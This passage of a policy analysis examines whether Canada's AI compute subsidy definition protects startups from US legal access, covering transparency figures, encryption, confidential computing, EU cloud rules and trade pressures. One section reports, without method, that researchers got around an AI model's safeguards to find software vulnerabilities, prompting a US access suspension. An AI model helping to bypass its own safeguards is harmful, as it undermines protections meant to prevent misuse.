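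Fekete and Salloum also cite British Columbia. After the United States passed the Patriot Act, the province restricted where its public bodies could keep personal information and who could have access to it. It removed the tightest restrictions in 2021 "so public bodies can use modern tools". Fekete and Salloum read this as an admission that absolute data sovereignty is unachievable. At the least, the province had decided that the rules' drawbacks outweighed their benefits, though it decided this before the current trade war.

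They also argue that technical safeguards can protect data. The CLOUD Act doesn't require a provider to decrypt anything, so if the customer keeps the encryption keys, the provider has nothing readable to hand over.

Osler advises businesses on such matters, and its clients would bear much of the cost of strict rules on where data can go. This interest doesn't make its argument wrong, but the evidence on how often foreign access happens comes from cloud companies, which have an even larger interest in reassuring customers.

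### What the cloud companies report

The most detailed figures are in Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report*, which covers July to December 2025. Police around the world made 190 requests for enterprise customers' data. Microsoft provided nothing in 96 cases, because it rejected the request, it had no data, the police withdrew the request, or they went to the customer instead. It had to provide some data in the other 94, including customers' content (such as emails and documents) in 45. American authorities were involved in 31 of those 45. Microsoft gave US law enforcement content stored outside the United States for only three non-American customers.

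| Microsoft's report for | Enterprise requests worldwide | Non-US customers whose content, stored outside the US, went to US law enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 166 | 1 |
| July–December 2024 | 173 | 5 |
| January–June 2025 | 168 | 5 |
| July–December 2025 | 190 | 3 |

That makes 14 customers in two years, or fewer if any appear twice. Microsoft places two of the 14 in Europe and gives no country for the rest, so some may be Canadian. None of the disclosures in the latest period involved content from Azure, Microsoft's service for renting out computing, which is the closest match to what the access fund subsidises.

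American investigators use their power over foreign data more often against individuals. In the same six months, they sent Microsoft 5,587 demands for consumer data, and 115 of these were warrants for content stored outside the United States.

AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act*, a page from Amazon's cloud business, reports no disclosures to the US government of enterprise or government customers' content stored outside the United States between 2020, when the company began reporting the number, and June 2025. The count covers only content, so it doesn't rule out disclosures of account records.

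AWS partly credits the US Justice Department. Since 2017, the department has advised prosecutors to normally ask a company for its own data before going to the company's cloud provider. Since May 2023, prosecutors who know that evidence is abroad have also needed approval from the department's international office before seeking an order against a provider in the United States.

Google has published separate numbers for business customers since 2020 (Chavez, 2020, *Providing transparency into government requests for enterprise data*). But Google's *Enterprise Cloud requests for customer information* is less useful here because it gives only the number of requests and the share that led to some disclosure, without separating out data stored abroad. Google also counts a cloud computing account as an enterprise customer only if it bills the account by offline invoice, which probably excludes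 many startups that pay by card.

### What the figures leave out

Microsoft's totals include requests that came with secrecy orders, so these orders leave less of a gap in the figures than one might expect. The company received 1,823 of them in the second half of 2025, attached to 32 per cent of American demands. Secrecy orders do weaken the claim that there are no documented Canadian cases, since a customer that doesn't know about a disclosure can't document it.

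Microsoft and Google both leave intelligence requests out of their enterprise figures, which is a much bigger omission. Microsoft reports these requests separately and only in wide bands, as American law requires. In the first half of 2025, it received between 0 and 499 orders for content under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), affecting between 33,500 and 33,999 accounts. That is far more than three, although one person can have several accounts and Microsoft doesn't report how many belonged to businesses or to Canadians.

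Under section 702 of FISA, the US government can target non-Americans outside the United States for surveillance and compel providers under US jurisdiction to help. Fekete and Salloum are right that the CLOUD Act concerns criminal investigations, but a provider under US jurisdiction may also have to comply with intelligence orders. Microsoft notes that a presidential directive forbids using section 702 to give American businesses a commercial advantage. That should reassure a startup worried about its trade secrets, as long as the directive stays in force.

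The figures also come from some of the world's largest companies, whereas Geist is concerned about Canadian-owned providers with American ties. A small provider has fewer customers who might interest investigators, but it may also be less able to resist a demand for data. Appleton proposes that Canada require telecoms and critical infrastructure companies to disclose their CLOUD Act exposure and how they respond to foreign demands. If Canada extended this rule to AI clouds, it would help startups compare suppliers.

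### Appleton's case for greater caution

Appleton starts from the Microsoft executive's answer to the French Senate in June 2025. Asked to guarantee that US authorities would never get French government data without French authorisation, the executive said, "Non, je ne peux pas le garantir" (no, I cannot guarantee it). In his conclusion, Appleton writes that this "removed any remaining doubt" about whether the CLOUD Act poses a risk to Canadian data.

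The testimony shows that disclosure is possible, which Fekete and Salloum never denied, but it isn't evidence that disclosure is common. It also came from an American company, though a Canadian-owned provider with a large American business would probably have to give the same answer.

Appleton's argument about the future is a bigger problem for Osler's position. He points to the US National Security Strategy of November 2025, which calls for agreements with dependent allies to be "sole-source contracts for our companies". He also cites a July 2025 White House plan that treats dominance in technology, including cloud computing, as a matter of national security. He expects Washington to use its CLOUD Act powers in this setting, so a low count from calmer years may be a poor guide to future use.

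The passages he quotes are about commerce, and he doesn't show that American prosecutors have begun seeking more Canadian data. Microsoft's count of foreign customers affected fell from five to three in the second half of 2025, but those numbers are too small to show a trend. Washington also has a commercial reason for restraint, because every publicised seizure of a foreign company's files would give foreign customers a reason to leave American clouds. But some of the restraint AWS describes comes from Justice Department policy, which the department could change without asking Congress.

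Appleton also cites Britain, which sent American providers more than 20,000 direct requests in two years under its CLOUD Act agreement, mostly to intercept communications. Britain rather than the United States made those requests, but they suggest how heavily a government may use a process that bypasses the other country's officials.

In practice, Geist's advice is closer to Osler's than his language suggests. He would have officials ask whether a provider is subject to US orders, how sensitive the data is, and whether encryption could keep the provider from reading it. If the provider is subject to US orders and the data is highly sensitive, he accepts either a Canadian-controlled alternative or strong technical protection. This is also a risk assessment, but officials would assume a provider is subject to US orders when in doubt, and they would not treat the rarity of past orders as lowering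 the risk.

### What a health startup gives its provider

The fund's current call for health and life sciences projects shows why the sensitivity of the data matters. For example, a startup might be building a model that reads emergency-room notes and flags patients who may have sepsis.

To train the model, the startup uploads notes on thousands of past patients. These notes are probably the most sensitive material it holds, and an American prosecutor investigating a drug company or a fraudulent clinic might want some of them. The startup can replace names and health numbers with codes before uploading the notes and keep the key elsewhere. That helps a good deal, but an unusual illness or an admission date may still identify someone.

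Once hospitals start using the product, each new note reaches the provider's machines as a prompt, the input a user sends to a model. In its transparency report, Anthropic classes prompts as content that investigators can request with a search warrant, though it received no requests for content in the first half of 2025. The startup can reduce this risk by deleting prompts as soon as the model has answered, because the provider can't hand over deleted data.

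The startup also stores the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. These may be the startup's most valuable property, but criminal investigators would rarely need them. Access to the weights could also compromise the patients' privacy, since models sometimes memorise pieces of their training data.

Encrypting stored files doesn't protect them while the model is training or running. For that, Fekete and Salloum suggest confidential computing, which runs the work in an isolated part of the hardware that the cloud provider can't see into. AWS similarly says that even its own operators can't get at customers' work on its Nitro System, whose design the security firm NCC Group has validated. A startup would need to check that any such protection covers the GPUs it rents.

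These tools only help customers who use them. Microsoft keeps customers' encryption keys by default, and even its largest customers usually prefer that because they worry about losing the keys. ISED's four conditions don't mention encryption. A health startup could therefore get a higher rate (80 per cent rather than 50) for using a Canadian-owned provider that can read its patients' notes than for using an American subsidiary that can't.

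### The loss of access in June 2026

A foreign government can also harm a company by cutting it off from a service. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released three days earlier, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered even its foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

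Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it trained a new filter to block the technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the models went offline, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised US agencies expanded early access to some future models.

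Canadian-owned compute alone would not have kept the models running for Canadians. Anthropic controls who can use the models, and the order applied to Anthropic and depended on users' nationality, so it didn't matter where the machines were or who owned them. Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. If Anthropic had been renting GPUs from a Canadian company in Ontario, it would still have had to cut off Canadian users.

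If the sepsis startup had run its own model, or an open one whose weights anyone can download, on a Canadian-owned provider's machines, the model would have kept working throughout June. It would also be harder for the US government to stop than the same model in an American company's data centre. Canadian ownership therefore has some value here, even if it doesn't keep the data away from American courts.

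The episode also shows that past cases can be a poor guide to risk. On 11 June, a count of such orders would have been zero, like Amazon's count of disclosures. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. A warrant is a narrower instrument, but the US government had shown that it could start using a rarely used power overnight.

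*Why Being Locked Out of Frontier AI is The Sovereignty Threat Canada Missed*, a July column by Geist (2026), argued that the United States could now "switch AI access on and off at its discretion". Geist wants Canada to use its trade negotiations to seek a legal assurance that Canadian firms will face the same security requirements as American ones and won't be excluded because of nationality. If Canada can't get that, he would ask for access to new models ahead of other allies. Either promise could be weak in a crisis, since trade agreements usually allow exceptions for national security, the reason Washington gave in June. Open models on Canadian machines would be a more dependable fallback, though Geist thinks many organisations can't rely on them alone.

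## What a stricter definition would require, and who could meet it

ISED could meet Geist's objection by adding conditions on foreign ties or encryption, but most of these would leave fewer eligible suppliers or raise costs. Geist called the underlying difficulty a "catch-22" in his December 2025 column, a year before the definition appeared. Small Canadian providers may have too few American ties for a US court to bind them, but they "lack the resources to develop a truly robust sovereign competitor". Large Canadian companies might be able to build one on a smaller scale than Amazon or Microsoft, but their US ties expose them to American orders.

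Geist doubts that most small providers have the money and technical skill that good cybersecurity requires. This supports the Osler lawyers' point that leaving a big cloud provider can make data less safe.

The catch-22 reflects today's market, and policy could ease it. If Ottawa guaranteed enough purchases, a domestic provider could grow without American customers. It would still need capital, though, and Canada's largest investors include pension funds that have extensive American investments and, in several cases, offices in New York. A US court might therefore order a fund that owned most of a provider to obtain the provider's data, much as it would order an American parent company to do so.

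Geist's remedy in the column is a privacy law that could work as a blocking statute. He doesn't propose an extra condition for suppliers, so the conditions ISED might add come from other people or from rules that other programmes and governments have drafted.

### A bar on American operations

The Treasury Board's standard of full legal control allows private providers that operate entirely under Canadian jurisdiction. ISED could turn that standard into a fifth condition by reserving the 80 per cent rate for providers with no operations in the United States. The condition would exclude the Canadian-owned companies that Geist worries about, including BCE and TELUS.

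A ban on US ties would be hard to draft. If it covered only offices, staff, subsidiaries and data centres, a provider could still serve sixty American customers from Ontario and perhaps come under a US court's jurisdiction. Extending it to customers would force providers to turn Americans away. It would also need to cover American contractors and investors who can access the data.

A strict definition would also discourage growth. Suppose a provider charges a startup $1 million, and an 80 per cent subsidy reduces the startup's cost to $200,000. If opening a Boston office cut the subsidy to 50 per cent, the startup would owe $500,000 unless the provider lowered its price, and keeping the startup's cost at $200,000 would mean lowering it to $400,000. Few companies would open the office on those terms, so the rule would tend to keep sovereign providers small, which is half of the catch-22.

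A milder rule would let providers expand abroad but require them to keep the foreign business separate. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposed EU law, does this for its more demanding categories of cloud service. A provider with a subsidiary outside the EU would have to separate it legally, technically and organisationally. Auditors would check that the subsidiary had no administrator accounts on the European systems and couldn't instruct European staff to disclose data. The subsidiary would also have to pass any foreign government's request to the European company.

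Separation would not protect Ontario files if a US court had jurisdiction over the Canadian parent itself, and the OVHcloud ruling suggests that a court may disregard the separation. Still, this condition would push providers towards the safest way of doing business in the United States without requiring them to leave.

### A duty to disclose exposure

Appleton's proposal that telecoms and critical infrastructure companies disclose their CLOUD Act exposure would be easier to apply. Disclosure wouldn't block any order under the Act, but it would let a startup distinguish a purely domestic provider from one with a large American business.

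In 2004, British Columbia passed a related law that required public bodies and their contractors to tell a minister about foreign demands for personal information. The EU proposal would similarly require foreign-controlled providers in its stricter categories to show auditors a record of foreign requests for customer data and how they responded, and evidence that they would inform the public body concerned.

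American secrecy orders are the obvious obstacle, because a startup could mistake a provider's enforced silence for a sign that it has received no orders. Disclosing past orders is also less useful for a young provider that has never had any.

A provider's own opinion of its legal position wouldn't help much either. The law on minimum contacts is uncertain enough that a cautious lawyer would write that the company "may" be subject to US jurisdiction, whether it had one American customer or a thousand. ISED would learn more by asking for facts, such as where the provider has staff and subsidiaries, who can log in to its Canadian systems, and who holds the encryption keys. It already asks for comparable facts from applicants to build its public supercomputer. Under its programme guide, they must identify who ultimately controls the site and disclose any foreign stake in that owner.

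A startup might ignore the answers if the cheapest sovereign provider had the most American ties. For health data, ISED could require the applicant to explain why the provider it chose was suitable, instead of just keeping the answers on file.

### Keys that only the customer holds

ITIF argues that a cloud's security in practice depends on control rather than domestic ownership or the location of servers. It proposes using government procurement to make encryption, access controls, audit rights and liability for breaches "non-negotiable conditions of service". ISED could apply the same idea to the subsidy by requiring providers to let customers keep their own encryption keys.

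The wording of a stricter definition would matter because many clouds offer "customer-managed keys", which let the customer decide when to use or delete a key but often leave it in the provider's system. To ensure that the provider has no readable data to hand over, the customer must keep the key somewhere the provider can't use it. AII's *Sovereignty Gap in Compute* (2026) points out that a buyer asking for sovereign compute might mean encryption with customer-managed keys, a facility with no internet connection, or immunity from foreign court orders, and that these have different costs.

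For stored files, customer-held keys avoid the catch-22, and they work as well at BCE as at a small provider in Quebec. Most of the burden falls on the startup, which needs people who can look after the keys and will lose its data if it loses the keys.

Customer-held encryption keys offer less protection during training, when the chips must process the data unencrypted. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) calls data at this stage "data in use". Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow to train a large model.

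Confidential computing, the isolated processing that Fekete and Salloum suggest, narrows this gap. Nvidia has offered it on data-centre GPUs since its Hopper generation. Each chip uses a secret key from the factory to sign a report of its identity and the software it is running. The customer checks the report against the manufacturer's records, a step called attestation, and only then releases the key that decrypts its data. The data stays encrypted while moving between the CPU and the GPU.

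Hopper didn't encrypt the fast links between GPUs, which made it less suitable for training one model across several of them. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, can encrypt those links too. The loss of speed is usually small when the chips spend most of their time calculating, and larger when a job constantly moves data in and out.

The protection is vulnerable to physical attacks, and a cloud provider has physical access to its servers. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They attached a cheap device to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, which also let them undermine attestation for Nvidia's GPUs. Chipmakers generally treat physical attacks as outside the technology's scope.

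An American court might not be able to make a provider attack its own machines. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock a phone, but dropped the demand before appeal courts could settle the question. Confidential computing would therefore make disclosure much harder but not impossible. It also requires the customer to trust the chipmaker, which is usually American.

No condition on providers would help if the prosecutor served the order on the startup instead. A Canadian AI company that sells to American hospitals may have stronger US ties than its cloud provider, and it can decrypt its own data. But the company would at least know about the order and could decide whether to fight it.

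A sensible ISED rule might require sovereign providers to offer customer-held encryption keys and confidential computing, and require projects that use patient records to use both where the hardware allows.

### A publicly funded supercomputer

The government could also run the computing itself, the other arrangement the Treasury Board associates with full legal control. A US court would have little basis for ordering a Canadian department to produce data, and the department could invoke the immunity that courts usually give foreign states. American investigators would normally have to use the treaty process.

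Ottawa would then pay for whole machines instead of part of a customer's bill, and would bear the risk of the chips becoming outdated. It would also need staff who could run and secure a modern AI system, and it would do less to create the private Canadian suppliers that the access fund is supposed to encourage.

Canada's AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program comes closest to this model. ISED is offering up to about $890 million over seven fiscal years for a supercomputer that a non-profit, a university or a group led by one of them would build and run. Companies can join only as partners. Public money supplies the resources that a small provider lacks, and the operator has less reason than a telecoms company to expand into the United States. A university may still have American ties, such as research contracts or a fundraising office, so ISED couldn't rule out a US court having jurisdiction.

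The programme's definition of sovereignty is looser than the access fund's in some respects. Canadian entities must either own the core infrastructure or control it by contract. Operators must give priority to keeping data in Canada, whereas the access fund requires providers to process and store it there. Torys' *Canada launches Artificial Intelligence Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* (2026) interprets this wording as allowing some foreign involvement. It notes that ISED asks for safeguards that "limit instances" in which a foreign party can restrict access. Later in its guide, however, ISED asks for safeguards to ensure that a foreign party can't restrict access at all.

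The supercomputer's operator faces stricter requirements for expertise. It must employ people with enough technical knowledge to exercise Canadian control in practice, and it must have the right to inspect suppliers' proprietary code under a confidentiality agreement. Canadian specialists could then review software changes before accepting them, which would make "decision-making authority" more meaningful than a Canadian majority on a board would.

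ISED also tells applicants to explain how they will identify, mitigate and manage "cross-border data access or legal issues". They should protect sensitive data carefully but avoid onerous security for research that doesn't use it. Applicants therefore have to consider foreign legal access, which the access fund's four conditions don't cover, but ISED doesn't demand exclusive Canadian jurisdiction.

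The department launched this programme in April 2026, seven months before it defined a sovereign compute provider, so it already had suitable wording. Applying that wording to the access fund would take more work, since ISED would be assessing many commercial clouds instead of one large project. It could ask each provider for a plan once and publish a list of accepted providers, which would also spare startups from collecting ownership documents.

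The supercomputer can't replace commercial clouds for most startups. Applicants must reserve some of its capacity for industry, possibly charging a fee to recover costs, but the programme is for research and development. A company whose model must serve hospitals around the clock will probably need another supplier. Applications closed on 1 June 2026, and ISED wants significant service about 18 months after it signs an agreement, so even a quick decision would have meant waiting until about December 2027.

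### Four levels of sovereignty in the EU

On 3 June 2026, the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would replace a single label with four levels of assurance. The Act is not yet law, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on 18 November. A week earlier, Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported on lawmakers' efforts to reduce dependence on foreign clouds.

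| Level | Can a foreign country or company control the provider? | Some of the other requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Infrastructure and data in the EU, unless the public body wants otherwise | The provider |
| 2 | Yes, if the provider prevents foreign access to data and foreign disruption | Staff and technical support in the EU; separation from subsidiaries abroad | Independent auditor |
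| 3 | No, unless the country has "associated" status | Staff must be EU citizens | Independent auditor |
| 4 | No | No foreign control over the development of software; a higher cybersecurity standard | Independent auditor |

The Commission left hardware out of the criteria, even for level 4, which Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) describes as the strictest. A provider could therefore use Nvidia chips at any level, but at level 4 it could not rely on software whose development an American company controls.

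ISED's ownership requirement resembles the one at level 3, but its definition lacks several requirements that begin at level 2. A Canadian-owned company might qualify for the 80 per cent subsidy even if American engineers maintained its systems overnight. A European provider with that arrangement would fail level 2, which requires all technical support to come from inside the EU.

The Commission's draft also includes an ownership test that ISED could use. Auditors would examine everyone who holds at least 5 per cent of the capital or votes, along with vetoes, rights to appoint directors, and loans or long contracts that give an outsider control. A 5 per cent holding wouldn't disqualify a company. Canadian officials could use the same evidence to judge the provider with six American funds among its shareholders, but they would still have to decide how much foreign influence to allow.

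Under the proposal circulated by the Council of the European Union, the level a public body needs would depend on what it does. Bodies whose work doesn't affect public order would use level 1. Other bodies, in fields such as defence, justice and critical services, would assess the risks and choose level 2, 3 or 4. The drafters expect that most public services won't need the highest levels. Buyers could depart from the rules if no suitable service existed, if a similar tender in the previous year had drawn no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost too much.

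Private companies would mostly be free to choose, although the Commission could impose measures on critical sectors. Canada's fund could usefully borrow the idea of setting the requirement by the sensitivity of the work. To get the top rate, a health startup could need audited separation and strong encryption, while other applicants would need only a Canadian-owned provider.

In *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*, Huynh (2026) calls the four levels a "price list" and expects them to bring higher prices and short-term gaps in capability for sensitive work. He thinks American and Chinese companies will keep much of the remaining work because Europe has no credible alternative at scale. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion and Zuzanna Warso (2026) argue that the Act is more likely to "preserve the status quo" than to help build an open European alternative. Both criticisms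 suggest that defining the levels carefully doesn't create suppliers who can meet them.

The levels also would not guarantee freedom from foreign courts, because the Commission would let a European provider keep foreign subsidiaries even at level 4. OVHcloud's dispute with Canada suggests this risk.

### Why British Columbia withdrew its strict rule

British Columbia had a strict rule for seventeen years, starting in 2004. Public bodies had to store personal information only in Canada and allow access to it only from there, with exceptions such as the person's consent. The rule followed the province's plan to hire the Canadian subsidiary of Maximus, an American company, to administer its public health insurance. A public-sector union went to court over the plan, and many people feared that US authorities could use the Patriot Act to obtain medical records.

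The rule covered universities, schools and hospitals as well as ministries, and it became harder to follow as ordinary software moved to the cloud. A university's teaching tool might store records in the United States, for example, or its vendor might have support staff there. During the pandemic, the province temporarily relaxed the rule so that public bodies could use video calls and other online services. In 2021 it repealed the main restrictions but required an assessment before public bodies stored sensitive personal information abroad.

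A large part of the problem was that the province applied nearly the same restriction to a class list as to a psychiatric record, so the cost grew with every new online service. The rule also focused on where people stored and viewed data, and didn't require providers to be outside American jurisdiction. A public body could comply by using an American company's data centre in Canada, as long as nobody had access from abroad.

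The Osler lawyers treat the repeal as a warning against strict sovereignty rules in general. But a subsidy is less restrictive than a ban, because a startup that couldn't find a qualifying provider could still claim the lower rate. The warning applies more strongly to federal contracts, where a department might have no lawful alternative.

### What Washington and Brussels might accept

Canada also has to consider how other governments would respond. In April, Geist (2026) argued that the US government was using the CLOUD Act to reach data wherever it is stored, and trade policy to press countries that try to move data beyond that reach. He drew on complaints about cloud computing and data sovereignty rules around the world in the 2026 National Trade Estimate, the US government's annual report on foreign trade barriers. Appleton reports in *The Rules Washington Is Writing* that the US government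 listed Canada's sovereign cloud initiative as a procurement concern.

That complaint is about government purchasing, and the access fund may be easier to defend. The Canada–United States–Mexico Agreement (CUSMA) generally prohibits a government from requiring companies to locate their computers in its territory in order to do business there. The fund only changes what customers pay, and the agreement's main rules on services and investment contain exceptions for subsidies. But the United States can press for changes even where Canada has complied. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives (2025), a progressive think tank, warned that likely American demands for closer cooperation on AI and digital trade would conflict with building Canadian cloud capacity.

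Of the possible conditions, Washington would probably object most to a bar on US operations, because Canada would be penalising its own companies for investing in the United States. Rules on disclosure and encryption could apply to every provider, whatever its nationality, which makes them harder to call discriminatory. ITIF is sceptical of sovereign clouds but supports a Canadian blocking statute that would require providers to challenge or narrow foreign orders that conflict with Canadian law.

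Geist (2026) reported in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 281* that leaders at the Canada–EU summit in Montreal in late October promised reciprocal access to cloud and AI markets and concluded Canada's first Digital Trade Agreement. A leaked draft of the summit statement had included a plan for Canada to gain associated status under the Cloud and AI Development Act. That status would let Canadian-controlled providers seek level 3 recognition, but the Commission can't grant it until the Act becomes law.

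*What If the U.S. Demanded This?* (Geist, 2026) lists the conditions and argues that Canadians would be alarmed if Washington proposed them. A country must have an EU decision recognising its privacy protection as adequate, keep its market open to European clouds, and give them equivalent access to public procurement. It must not obstruct the supply of advanced technology, and it must not make providers disrupt services or enforce sanctions that European law doesn't recognise. It also must not have powers over providers that conflict with European limits on foreign governments' access to data.

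The condition on government access could be awkward for Canada. Suppose a Toronto company hosts sensitive files for a French ministry in Paris. A Canadian judge might order the parent company to produce them, and the OVHcloud ruling suggests that French objections wouldn't necessarily prevent it. The Commission could reasonably ask whether Canada should limit its production orders before Canadian companies could host such data.

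The market conditions could limit a stricter Canadian definition too. OVHcloud's Canadian data centres are foreign-owned, so the access fund pays a smaller share of the bill for their customers than for a Canadian rival's customers. European negotiators might accept this as ordinary industrial support, or argue that it breaks the promise of reciprocal access. Extending the same preference to federal cloud contracts would conflict more directly with the requirement for equivalent access to procurement.

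European business could nonetheless help a Canadian provider escape the catch-22 by letting it grow without opening an office in the United States, though it would then have to deal with European jurisdiction. For example, a company with data centres in Ontario and Frankfurt might stay out of reach of American courts, but a German court could still have power over it.
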